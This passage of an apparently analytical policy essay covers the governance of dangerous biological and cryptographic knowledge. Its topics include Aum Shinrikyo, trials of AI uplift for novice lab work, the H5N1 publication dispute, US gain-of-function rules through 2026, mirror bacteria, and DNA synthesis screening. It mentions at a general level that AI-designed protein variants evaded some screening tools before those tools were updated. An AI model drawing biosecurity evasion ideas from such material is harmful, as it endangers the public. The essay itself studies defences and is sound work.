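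Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the usual example of a group outside government that faced this barrier. It had money, laboratories and members with science degrees. In the early 1990s it tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, apparently without killing anyone. But its sarin attacks killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least twelve on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. They concluded that a group like Aum could develop chemical weapons more easily than biological ones, and they considered tacit knowledge an important obstacle.

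But Aum's anthrax also failed because the sect had a vaccine strain that posed little danger to people, which a good microbiologist could have told them. The failure therefore came from a lack of advice as well as a lack of practice, and advice is much easier to supply.

### Automation and AI advice

Most of this evidence comes from the twentieth century. Since then, manufacturers have turned many laboratory steps into kits and automated machines, and researchers can pay outside laboratories to do others. An AI model can answer questions as they arise and examine a photograph of a failed experiment, so it may supply some of what people once learned from an experienced colleague. In the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists tested on questions in their own specialities.

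*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether access to AI models helps beginners do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. On the main measure, 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

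The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people in either group completed the sequence that the trial could have detected only a very large benefit on that measure.

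The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may gain more from an adviser because they can already do the manual work. Its models are more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026. Practical skill is probably still an obstacle, but governments would be unwise to assume that it is as large an obstacle as it was for Aum.

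### Open research and the published exclusion

Secrecy also slows research in the country that imposes it, because scientists there need one another's results. In 1982 American defence officials objected to about a hundred papers shortly before an optics conference in San Diego, and the authors withdrew them. That same year, a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that the Soviet Union had obtained much Western technology, but very little of it through open scientific communication.

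President Reagan largely accepted the panel's view in National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985. The directive concerns fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as distinct from industrial development and production. The government may restrict federally funded fundamental research or its publication only by classifying the research, except where a statute provides for other restrictions.

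Before awarding a grant, agencies are supposed to decide whether to classify the research. This protects researchers from officials who change their minds when a paper is ready, but it works badly when the danger appears only in the results, as with two papers on H5N1 bird flu in 2011. Harris and colleagues note that biologists have strongly opposed limits on publishing their findings.

American export rules similarly protect publication. They treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", so a professor could need a licence to show a foreign student how a controlled machine works. But under the published exclusion, most unclassified information and software falls outside the rules once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, whether in a journal, in a public library, at an open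 conference or on a website. The main exceptions are some encryption software and certain files for 3D-printing guns. A related rule exempts fundamental research that scientists intend to publish.

Because export controls generally exclude published information, an engineer may need a licence to email a controlled design to one foreign company but usually does not need one to post it on a public website. This seems perverse if the purpose is to keep the design from foreign armies. Defenders can answer that a licence achieves nothing once anybody can download the design, and that requiring a licence to publish would be a prior restraint, an objection some courts accepted in the 1990s disputes over encryption code. The exclusion still leaves the decision to publish with whoever owns the information. Companies usually keep valuable designs secret for commercial reasons, which also keeps them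 from foreign armies, but only while the owner expects to earn more from secrecy than from publication.

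## Oversight of biological research

Biologists have tried to set conditions on dangerous research when a researcher plans an experiment or applies for funding, because by the time an editor receives the paper, the experiment is over and several people know how to repeat it. They first set such conditions in 1974 for recombinant DNA, a technique that joins genetic material from different organisms so that a bacterium copies the combination as it divides.

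### Asilomar

The worry began with a plan by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacterium escaped and infected people. Berg postponed the experiment in 1971. Two years later other Californian researchers found a much easier way to put foreign DNA into bacteria, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the risks.

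In July 1974 the committee published a letter in *Science*. It asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would copy DNA from animal viruses inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but apparently nobody defied it. The request was fairly easy to accept, since few laboratories could yet do the work and the signatories were postponing their own experiments.

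The following February about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match each experiment's precautions to its estimated danger. Some precautions were physical, such as filtered air and restricted entry. Others were biological. Sydney Brenner, a geneticist based in Britain, urged his colleagues to use bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory, so that safety would depend less on everyone being careful. The participants also advised against a few experiments altogether, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

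The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and made compliance a condition of NIH grants, so a university that broke the rules could lose its funding. Other federal agencies followed. The guidelines still work this way, as NIH (2026) explains in a summary of proposed changes.

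The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda. They had a few days to agree on laboratory safety, and a debate about weapons might well have prevented any agreement. But containment rules do not stop people who intend to release a pathogen, and Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons network.

The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, which had no grants to lose. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended the rules to everyone, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. Most companies said they would comply voluntarily. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own ordinance, which covered companies as well as Harvard.

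NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments needed little or no special approval. Specialists had concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In one set of tests, bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus were much less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Nobody had traced an illness to the new technique. Nothing since then suggests that the scientists who wanted looser rules were wrong about ordinary laboratory work, although critics could object that they had also produced much of the evidence. NIH was able to start with strict rules and loosen them because researchers can test whether a bacterium survives outside the laboratory, but they have no similar test for whether somebody will misuse a result.

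### The H5N1 papers

Misuse received more attention after 2001, when Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Some feared that a terrorist could alter smallpox in the same way. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a microbe easier to transmit. The US government then created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could advise but could not stop an experiment or a paper.

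The board faced its hardest case in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. NIH had paid for both projects. Fouchier described his result at a conference in September, and the groups submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

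In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals print the main conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the details to researchers and health officials who needed them. In January 2012 thirty-nine flu researchers announced a sixty-day halt to such experiments, but the halt lasted a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the researchers resumed work shortly before new American funding rules appeared in February 2013.

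Meanwhile, a World Health Organization meeting, made up mostly of flu specialists, had favoured full publication. The American board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. Members had also heard new evidence that the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Board member Michael Osterholm complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

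Redaction failed partly for practical reasons. American export controls exempt published research, but the exemption would not have covered details the journals left out, so sending those details to a foreign health ministry might have required a licence. Freedom-of-information law might also have forced the government to release them to anyone who asked. Officials found no workable solution to either problem in the time they had. Nobody appears to have misused the papers since, but this is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because few groups want to start a pandemic and fewer have the skill.

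The Dutch government instead told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science*, an American journal. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. European export rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and his employer, Erasmus Medical Center, argued in court that these exemptions covered the paper. A Dutch court disagreed in 2013, partly because the research had a practical aim. Two years later an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether the exemptions applied, reasoning that Erasmus already had its licence and had nothing left to gain.

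The Dutch approach avoids the gap left in American law by the exclusion for published information, but it lets a licensing official who may know little virology delay a scientific paper. In practice, the licence's only effect was to set a precedent that lasted two years.

### From a funding pause to a funding ban

American officials concluded that they should review projects before paying for them. On 29 March 2012, the government issued a policy that required agencies to look for dangerous experiments among the projects they funded. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities a similar duty. Both policies applied to "dual use research of concern". *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (Revill, Husbands and Bowman, 2018) distinguishes this category from the much larger body of research that someone could misuse.

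In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most such research is harmless, and the pause covered only studies likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

| Date | American measure | Research it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Reviews by agencies and universities | Seven kinds of experiment with fifteen listed microbes and toxins |
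| October 2014 to December 2017 | Funding pause | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease |
| December 2017 | Health department review before funding | Work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen |
| May 2024 | Combined policy, due to start in May 2025 | A longer list of microbes, plus work that might give a pathogen pandemic potential |
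| July 2026 | Funding ban, with review of uncertain cases | Seven outcomes with any biological agent, if serious harm to society could result |

The 2017 framework replaced the pause with a committee in the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department. NIH and other agencies had to refer risky proposals to it before funding them. By 2022 the committee had reviewed only three. Because the agencies chose which proposals to refer, it is unclear whether scientists rarely propose such work or the agencies referred only some of it. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) concluded that the framework's words "reasonably anticipated" allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*.

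A referral test based on what researchers expect will miss surprising results, and a funder has some reason to expect nothing alarming from a project it likes. NIH, for example, decided that a grant for research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan did not need referral for further review. In 2021 it disclosed that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and described this as unexpected. The viruses in that experiment were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have started the pandemic.

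In May 2024 the White House merged the earlier rules into a broader policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus but regretted that the public would learn so little about individual projects. COGR, an association of research institutions, warned of "substantial new burdens".

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, one day before the policy was due to take effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy and called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. NIH suspended projects in June. The deadline passed without a new policy, as Reason (2025) reported in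 September, so for more than a year researchers faced a suspension without knowing what would follow it.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States and abroad, and for life sciences research that involves countries or foreign institutions "of concern". It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH director called it the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

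In late 2026 the ban is government policy, but the system for deciding uncertain cases may not yet be working. Agencies had 90 days to set up a single review body and 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance, though another passage of the same policy allows 180 days for the guidance, until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps suspended projects on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist, and agencies do not seem to have publicly announced either.

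Older rules continue alongside the ban. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, use or transfer listed microbes and toxins, including in private laboratories. The recombinant DNA guidelines remain in force for now. In August NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards, including unmodified natural germs. NIH accepted comments until 19 October.

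### Who decides, and about what

Under the 2026 policy, the scientist applying for funding makes the first decision. Suppose a virologist wants to adapt a human flu virus to mice to test a vaccine. Changing which species a virus can infect is one of the policy's seven listed outcomes. The virologist Wain-Hobson notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven come from the Fink committee's list. Work with a listed outcome counts as dangerous only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. The applicant has to judge both points and sign a statement.

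If the proposed work clearly does not qualify, the university certifies the statement and the proposal goes to the funding agency as usual. If the work might qualify, the virologist and a university panel of at least five experts analyse its risks and benefits and write a plan to change the experiment so that it cannot produce a banned outcome. The new federal body then has about ninety days to make a recommendation, and the agency decides. A scientist whose funded project unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop and report it within twenty-four hours. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

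The line between banned research and research that needs review is vague. Research is banned if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome, and goes to review if it "could potentially" do so. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgement of relevant experts but gives no numbers. A footnote also directs reviewers to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the harm. Even the ban therefore depends on case-by-case judgement. Lipsitch said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that implementation could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

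A vague definition with heavy penalties is likely to affect honest scientists most. A careful virologist may drop a useful project rather than risk five years without grants, while a careless one may simply sign a statement denying any danger. The federal body may audit up to a quarter of these statements, which should help, but its auditors will have to apply the same vague definition.

The ban does not cover privately funded work at institutions without federal money, and neither did the 1976 guidelines. The policy only encourages such institutions to set up similar reviews, and states that stopping all dangerous research would require new legislation. Universities that receive federal money must report risky projects funded by others, which closes part of the gap. Purely computational work, including software that designs new organisms, is also generally exempt until someone proposes to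 make the result in a laboratory. Other countries set their own rules. The law professor Alta Charo told the workshop that, according to Revill and colleagues, no international institution has both the mandate and the capacity to oversee such research, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

### The dispute over lost research

Virologists say the restrictions have already stopped valuable work. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH on behalf of forty organisations about the suspension of "dozens of grants", some for research long considered essential to public health (ASM 2025). A year later the society objected that the new definitions were too broad and would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks (ASM 2026). These scientists have grants at stake, but they are also best placed to know which experiments have stopped.

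Critics answer that the old system let funders judge their own projects. Draft findings by the government's biosecurity board identified wide gaps in oversight and noted that private research went largely unseen, according to the campaign group U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. Bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would have created an independent board to approve risky projects. The 2026 policy describes its new body as "independent third-party", and members must have no conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies establish it, its members include officials, and its advice goes back to the agency that wants to fund the project. This is better than letting each agency choose which projects anyone else sees, but it falls well short of what the bills proposed.

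Neither side has strong evidence about the value of the research. For *High Risk Research* (2026), GAO reviewed eighteen publications and interviewed eight experts. Most of the experts agreed that the work had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. None of the publications identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such research, though one expert thought that COVID-19 had, "beyond a reasonable doubt". The sample is small, and the central dispute may be partly about what counts as a benefit. Basic research often contributes to a vaccine through several later studies, so critics who demand a direct link will seldom find one, while defenders can claim an indirect link for almost any study.

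In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson complains that nobody compared the risks and benefits of the H5N1 work before it began. The criticism is fair even if the work was worth doing. The evidence supports review by people with no stake in the project more clearly than it supports a ban, because outside review can identify a bad experiment without anyone having to prove in advance that a whole field is useless.

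### A restraint agreed in advance

In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists, including Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, urged in *Science* that nobody create mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, and living things generally use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Human immune defences might fail to recognise it, and so might the viruses and other microbes that keep natural bacteria in check. The scientists feared that it could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop it.

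No one can yet make a mirror organism, and the paper estimated that doing so was at least a decade away. Some of its authors had worked towards that goal and gave it up. The paper proposed that funders refuse to support such work but allow research on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A footnote in the 2026 American policy already includes the creation of mirror organisms in its funding ban.

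As in 1974, the scientists asking for restraint were giving up work of their own. Restraint is also easier than it was in the H5N1 debate because no laboratory has a finished result to publish and no company depends on the product. But Berg's committee asked for a pause until researchers could find safe conditions, whereas the scientists warning about mirror life want the restraint to last unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not real. In the 1970s, experiments could help settle how dangerous *E. coli* was, but testing a mirror bacterium directly would require making one, so researchers have to rely on studies of its separate molecules.

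Funders face a harder choice over research that leads towards a mirror bacterium. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure with which cells build proteins, could produce useful medicines, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. If funders wait to act until somebody proposes making the whole organism, most of the difficult work may already be published. Refusing to support mirror ribosomes would mean giving up a likely medical benefit to prevent a danger that nobody has been able to measure.

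## Screening customers and orders: synthetic DNA

Refusing a grant does not stop someone who can work without one, but that person would probably still have to buy DNA from a specialist company that makes it to order. Biologists send these companies a sequence as text and receive the DNA by post, for work on enzymes, vaccines or diagnostic tests. The company can therefore check both the sequence and the customer before it makes anything.

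Banks follow similar "know your customer" rules, which require them to identify account holders and report suspicious payments. The US government has proposed such checks for cloud computing. These rules rely on an intermediary that honest and dishonest customers both need. Most customers do little more than fill in a form, while the intermediary stops or reports the suspicious ones. This is faster than export licensing, but the government depends on a company that loses money whenever it turns a customer away. The checks also achieve little if customers can easily find a seller who doesn't screen them, or can make the product themselves.

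### One order

When a university laboratory places its first order with a DNA synthesis company, perhaps for part of an anthrax toxin gene to test a vaccine, the company collects a name, institution and delivery address, and checks the name against government watchlists. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance from 2024 (American, British, industry and international). All four call for a basic check on every customer, and for closer checks when an order contains a "sequence of concern", meaning one that could help somebody build a dangerous biological agent.

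Software then compares the order, and the proteins its DNA could encode, with databases of known sequences. Under the American guidance of 2010, an order needed follow-up if its closest match was a microbe or toxin on a government control list, as it would be for the anthrax gene.

A human expert reviews each match, because most have an innocent explanation. Dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, and people who study a disease need its genes. Under the industry's protocol, the reviewer can accept the order, reject it or ask for more checks on the customer. The company may then ask what the gene is for, look for publications or grants on the subject, and have the biosafety officer at the customer's university confirm the project. If the answers make sense, the company fills the order. Otherwise it refuses, and under American guidance it should contact the FBI. It keeps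 the records for several years.

The customer's purpose is the hardest part of an order to judge. Carter and colleagues report that customers often write only "research purposes". An expert on one pathogen may also know little about another. At one workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess flagged sequences from several microbes and said he had "new appreciation for the other side". Signs of legitimacy also differ between countries. Researchers at well-established universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal e-mail addresses, and some highly regarded laboratories have no formal approval process for a biosafety officer to sign. Checks designed around American universities would delay legitimate scientists elsewhere.

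### What false alarms cost

Dangerous orders are so rare that reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. A hypothetical company receives 100,000 orders a year, one of which is dangerous. Its software catches 95 per cent of dangerous orders, and each alarm costs $100 in specialist time to review.

| Harmless orders that trigger an alarm | False alarms a year | Review cost per order received | Chance that an alarm is real |
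|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 5,000 | $5.00 | 1 in 5,260 |
| 1 per cent | 1,000 | $1.00 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1 per cent | 100 | $0.10 | 1 in 106 |

If the company makes $10 on an average order, reviews take half its profit in the top row and 1 per cent in the bottom row. Raising the detection rate from 95 to 99 per cent would hardly affect the cost, since there is only one dangerous order to find. The false-alarm rate therefore largely determines whether a company can afford to screen. It probably also affects the quality of the reviews, because a reviewer who has just cleared a thousand harmless orders may expect the next one to be harmless.

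False alarms also delay customers' orders. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), short pieces of DNA can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces in about a week. A two-day review would triple the wait for the short pieces.

The problem has grown because the price of DNA has fallen while the cost of expert review has not. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) summarises comments that the US government collected in 2020. Respondents said that screening made up a markedly larger share of the cost of short DNA than before.

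### From voluntary screening to funding rules

Companies began screening before any government required it. In 2002 scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a small piece of the smallpox genome, designed to be harmless, delivered to a house in London. Companies worried that a disaster involving one firm's DNA would damage the whole market and lead to badly designed laws.

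Gene synthesis companies disagreed about how much to spend on preventing misuse. In 2009 two large producers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed screening orders automatically against a prepared list, with no human reviewer. Epstein and colleagues recount that critics thought this less effective than what many firms already did, and the two companies dropped the proposal within months. That November they joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required human review. The five founders made 80 per cent of all synthesised genes, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, so a voluntary agreement among them could cover most of the market.

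The US health department's 2010 guidance was also voluntary, and a 2015 review found that companies widely followed it. A 2023 revision extended the guidance to RNA and single-stranded DNA, to harmful sequences from microbes not on any control list, and to resellers, users and makers of DNA-printing machines. It also shortened the stretch of sequence that software should examine from 200 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) to 50. Shorter stretches are more likely to resemble a dangerous sequence by chance, so the change made false alarms harder to avoid.

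In 2024 the White House turned much of this guidance into a condition of federal research funding. From 26 April 2025, federally funded biologists were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they followed the new framework. The rule applied to buyers, but it also put pressure on sellers, because *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal money. A draft of the framework had defined a sequence of concern as any sequence found only in a listed microbe, but the final version covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The narrower definition should reduce false alarms, provided biologists know what each gene does.

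On 5 May 2025, nine days after the requirement was due to start, President Trump stopped funding for some gain-of-function research and ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. No replacement appeared for eighteen months, and meanwhile even specialists disagreed about which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues considered the framework rescinded, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treated it as in force until officials replaced it. In October 2026 the lawyer Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, still expected the framework's stricter second stage to begin on 13 October, and noted that the promised instructions had not appeared.

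The replacement came on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that favours mandatory screening, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers to federally funded researchers will need certification and can no longer vouch for themselves. They must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also maintain the list of concern and test both software and suppliers with simulated attacks. The companies that run the software must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Researchers who buy elsewhere can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

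These are large improvements on paper, but the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and NIST's duties depend on its budget. Under the previous framework, NIST was supposed to write technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to design tests, but neither had finished when Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

| Place | Measure | Who has to comply | Status in late 2026 |
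|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued; full effect in October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | Every company that sells synthetic DNA or DNA-printing machines in the country | Before Congress |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Published |
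| European Union | Biotech Act | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private companies as well as public bodies | Stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) expect the EU to adopt its proposed law in 2027. National authorities would audit sellers, and fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue. The House of Representatives has its own bill, H.R. 10197, and NTI wants Congress to merge it with the Senate's bill and pass the combined version early in the session that begins in January 2027.

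### Tests of the system

The researchers Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported in May 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had filled their test orders, based on the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the companies belonged to the industry consortium. The consortium called the study misleading because the companies knew the orders came from people connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It said its members had screened both orders and customers correctly.

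The consortium has a point, since established virologists are the customers who ought to receive such DNA. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how a stranger would fare than the headline figure suggests. But the figure does not distinguish companies that recognised the order and decided to trust the customer from those that noticed nothing. Interviews with eighteen companies, published around the same time, found that practices varied considerably, which the interviewers blamed on a lack of standardised oversight.

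A study published in *Science* in October 2025 tested the software alone. Researchers from Microsoft, several DNA companies and other organisations used AI to design variants of harmful proteins, found that some screening tools failed to flag them, and then helped develop an update. Epstein and colleagues report that in a second attempt the software caught all but 3 per cent of the malicious orders. The result is encouraging, but the team knew what it was looking for and worked with the companies affected. Screening software evidently needs regular updates, so a law that required one particular method would soon be out of date.

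Some biologists doubt that screening matters much. Epstein and colleagues describe a view that screening requirements are "largely performative" because universities already supervise the people who use the DNA. Others point out that people can obtain pathogens in other ways, and that using the DNA still requires tacit knowledge. These objections are a good reason not to treat screening as the main defence against biological attack, but a weaker reason to abandon it. Screening adds little burden when false alarms are few, and it matters most if AI advice or laboratory automation makes the later steps easier.

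### Who pays, and who stays outside

A company that screens carefully pays for reviewers and sometimes turns away a sale, while the public gets most of the benefit. Gammack, an executive of a DNA company, makes this complaint in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and adds that competitors who skip screening may win the order. Reporting a customer is also awkward, because companies depend on customers trusting them with unpublished work.

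This is why many sellers have asked for regulation. In June 2026, heads of American DNA manufacturers, Nobel laureates and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Large producers may also have a commercial motive. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a rule could entrench these firms because they can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small competitors.

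Free software reduces that advantage. One free system, SecureDNA, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted, so the customer's design stays private and nobody can use the database as a guide to dangerous sequences. Encryption avoids some of the exposure that made biotechnology companies resist treaty inspectors. Companies that screen orders still have to pay for human review.

The new American policy does not cover companies and individuals without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts about a quarter of American research on human pathogens in that category. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private buyers may screen everyone for convenience, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to.

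The United States has more influence abroad as a buyer of synthetic DNA than as a seller of goods that foreign competitors also make. Americans buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign companies that want those customers have a reason to screen. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules for the whole market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, though companies that do not need American customers can still ignore those rules. China has no national screening rules, but BGI, one of its largest producers, has joined the industry consortium.

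The funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, though up to one in five might still not do both (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Screening at that level would make a dangerous purchase harder and riskier, especially for somebody who does not know the industry, but it would protect much less against a patient and well-informed buyer.

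Benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, weaken the arrangement further because no company receives the order. A manufacturer can check who buys the machine, and the Australia Group's members control exports of the more capable ones, but neither step controls what the owner prints later. The November policy therefore requires machines bought with federal research money to refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Commenters on earlier guidance noted that somebody would also have to track each machine through resale and repair. Monrad and colleagues also argue that recent technical advances make screening gene-length orders insufficient on its own, which makes the machines more important. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing the machines.

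## Cryptography: export licences, key escrow and the courts

DNA companies can screen orders because most customers cannot make the product themselves, but anyone with one copy of an encryption program can make another. The United States nevertheless licensed encryption exports as arms exports from the early Cold War until the 1990s.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of good encryption equipment were governments. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, wanted its targets to keep using systems it could read, and the State Department put encryption on its list of munitions. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, quoted an official who explained that the spread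 of such products would help foreign targets, including terrorists and drug smugglers as well as armies, hide information from the US government.

Businesses came to need encryption when their computers began to communicate over networks. People on the telephone can recognise each other's voices or ring back, but computers exchanging payments have no such informal checks, so they need cryptography to establish that a message is genuine as well as to keep it private. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, point out that nobody can distinguish a system fit for a billion-dollar bank transfer from one fit for a top-secret message. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules, and Diffie had helped to invent much of the technology in dispute. Their history favours industry, although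 it explains the intelligence agencies' reasons with some care.

The munitions rules suited arms dealers better than software companies. An exporter needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, but companies that sold through shops and resellers often could not do this. Officials could also refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent product elsewhere.

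### The NSA and the universities

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), designed at IBM, to protect sensitive but unclassified official information. IBM had started with a 128-bit key and reportedly cut it to 56 bits after discussions with the NSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Critics suspected that the agency wanted a cipher it could break and others could not. A Senate inquiry, summarised in the Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient but had not tampered with the design. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, disclosed that the team had protected DES against a powerful attack that academics did not publish until around 1990. The NSA probably wanted a cipher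 with no weakness except its short key.

Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University had published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, perhaps by courier. In a public-key system, each person has two related keys, and publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Strangers could now communicate securely, which made encryption practical for trade over a network.

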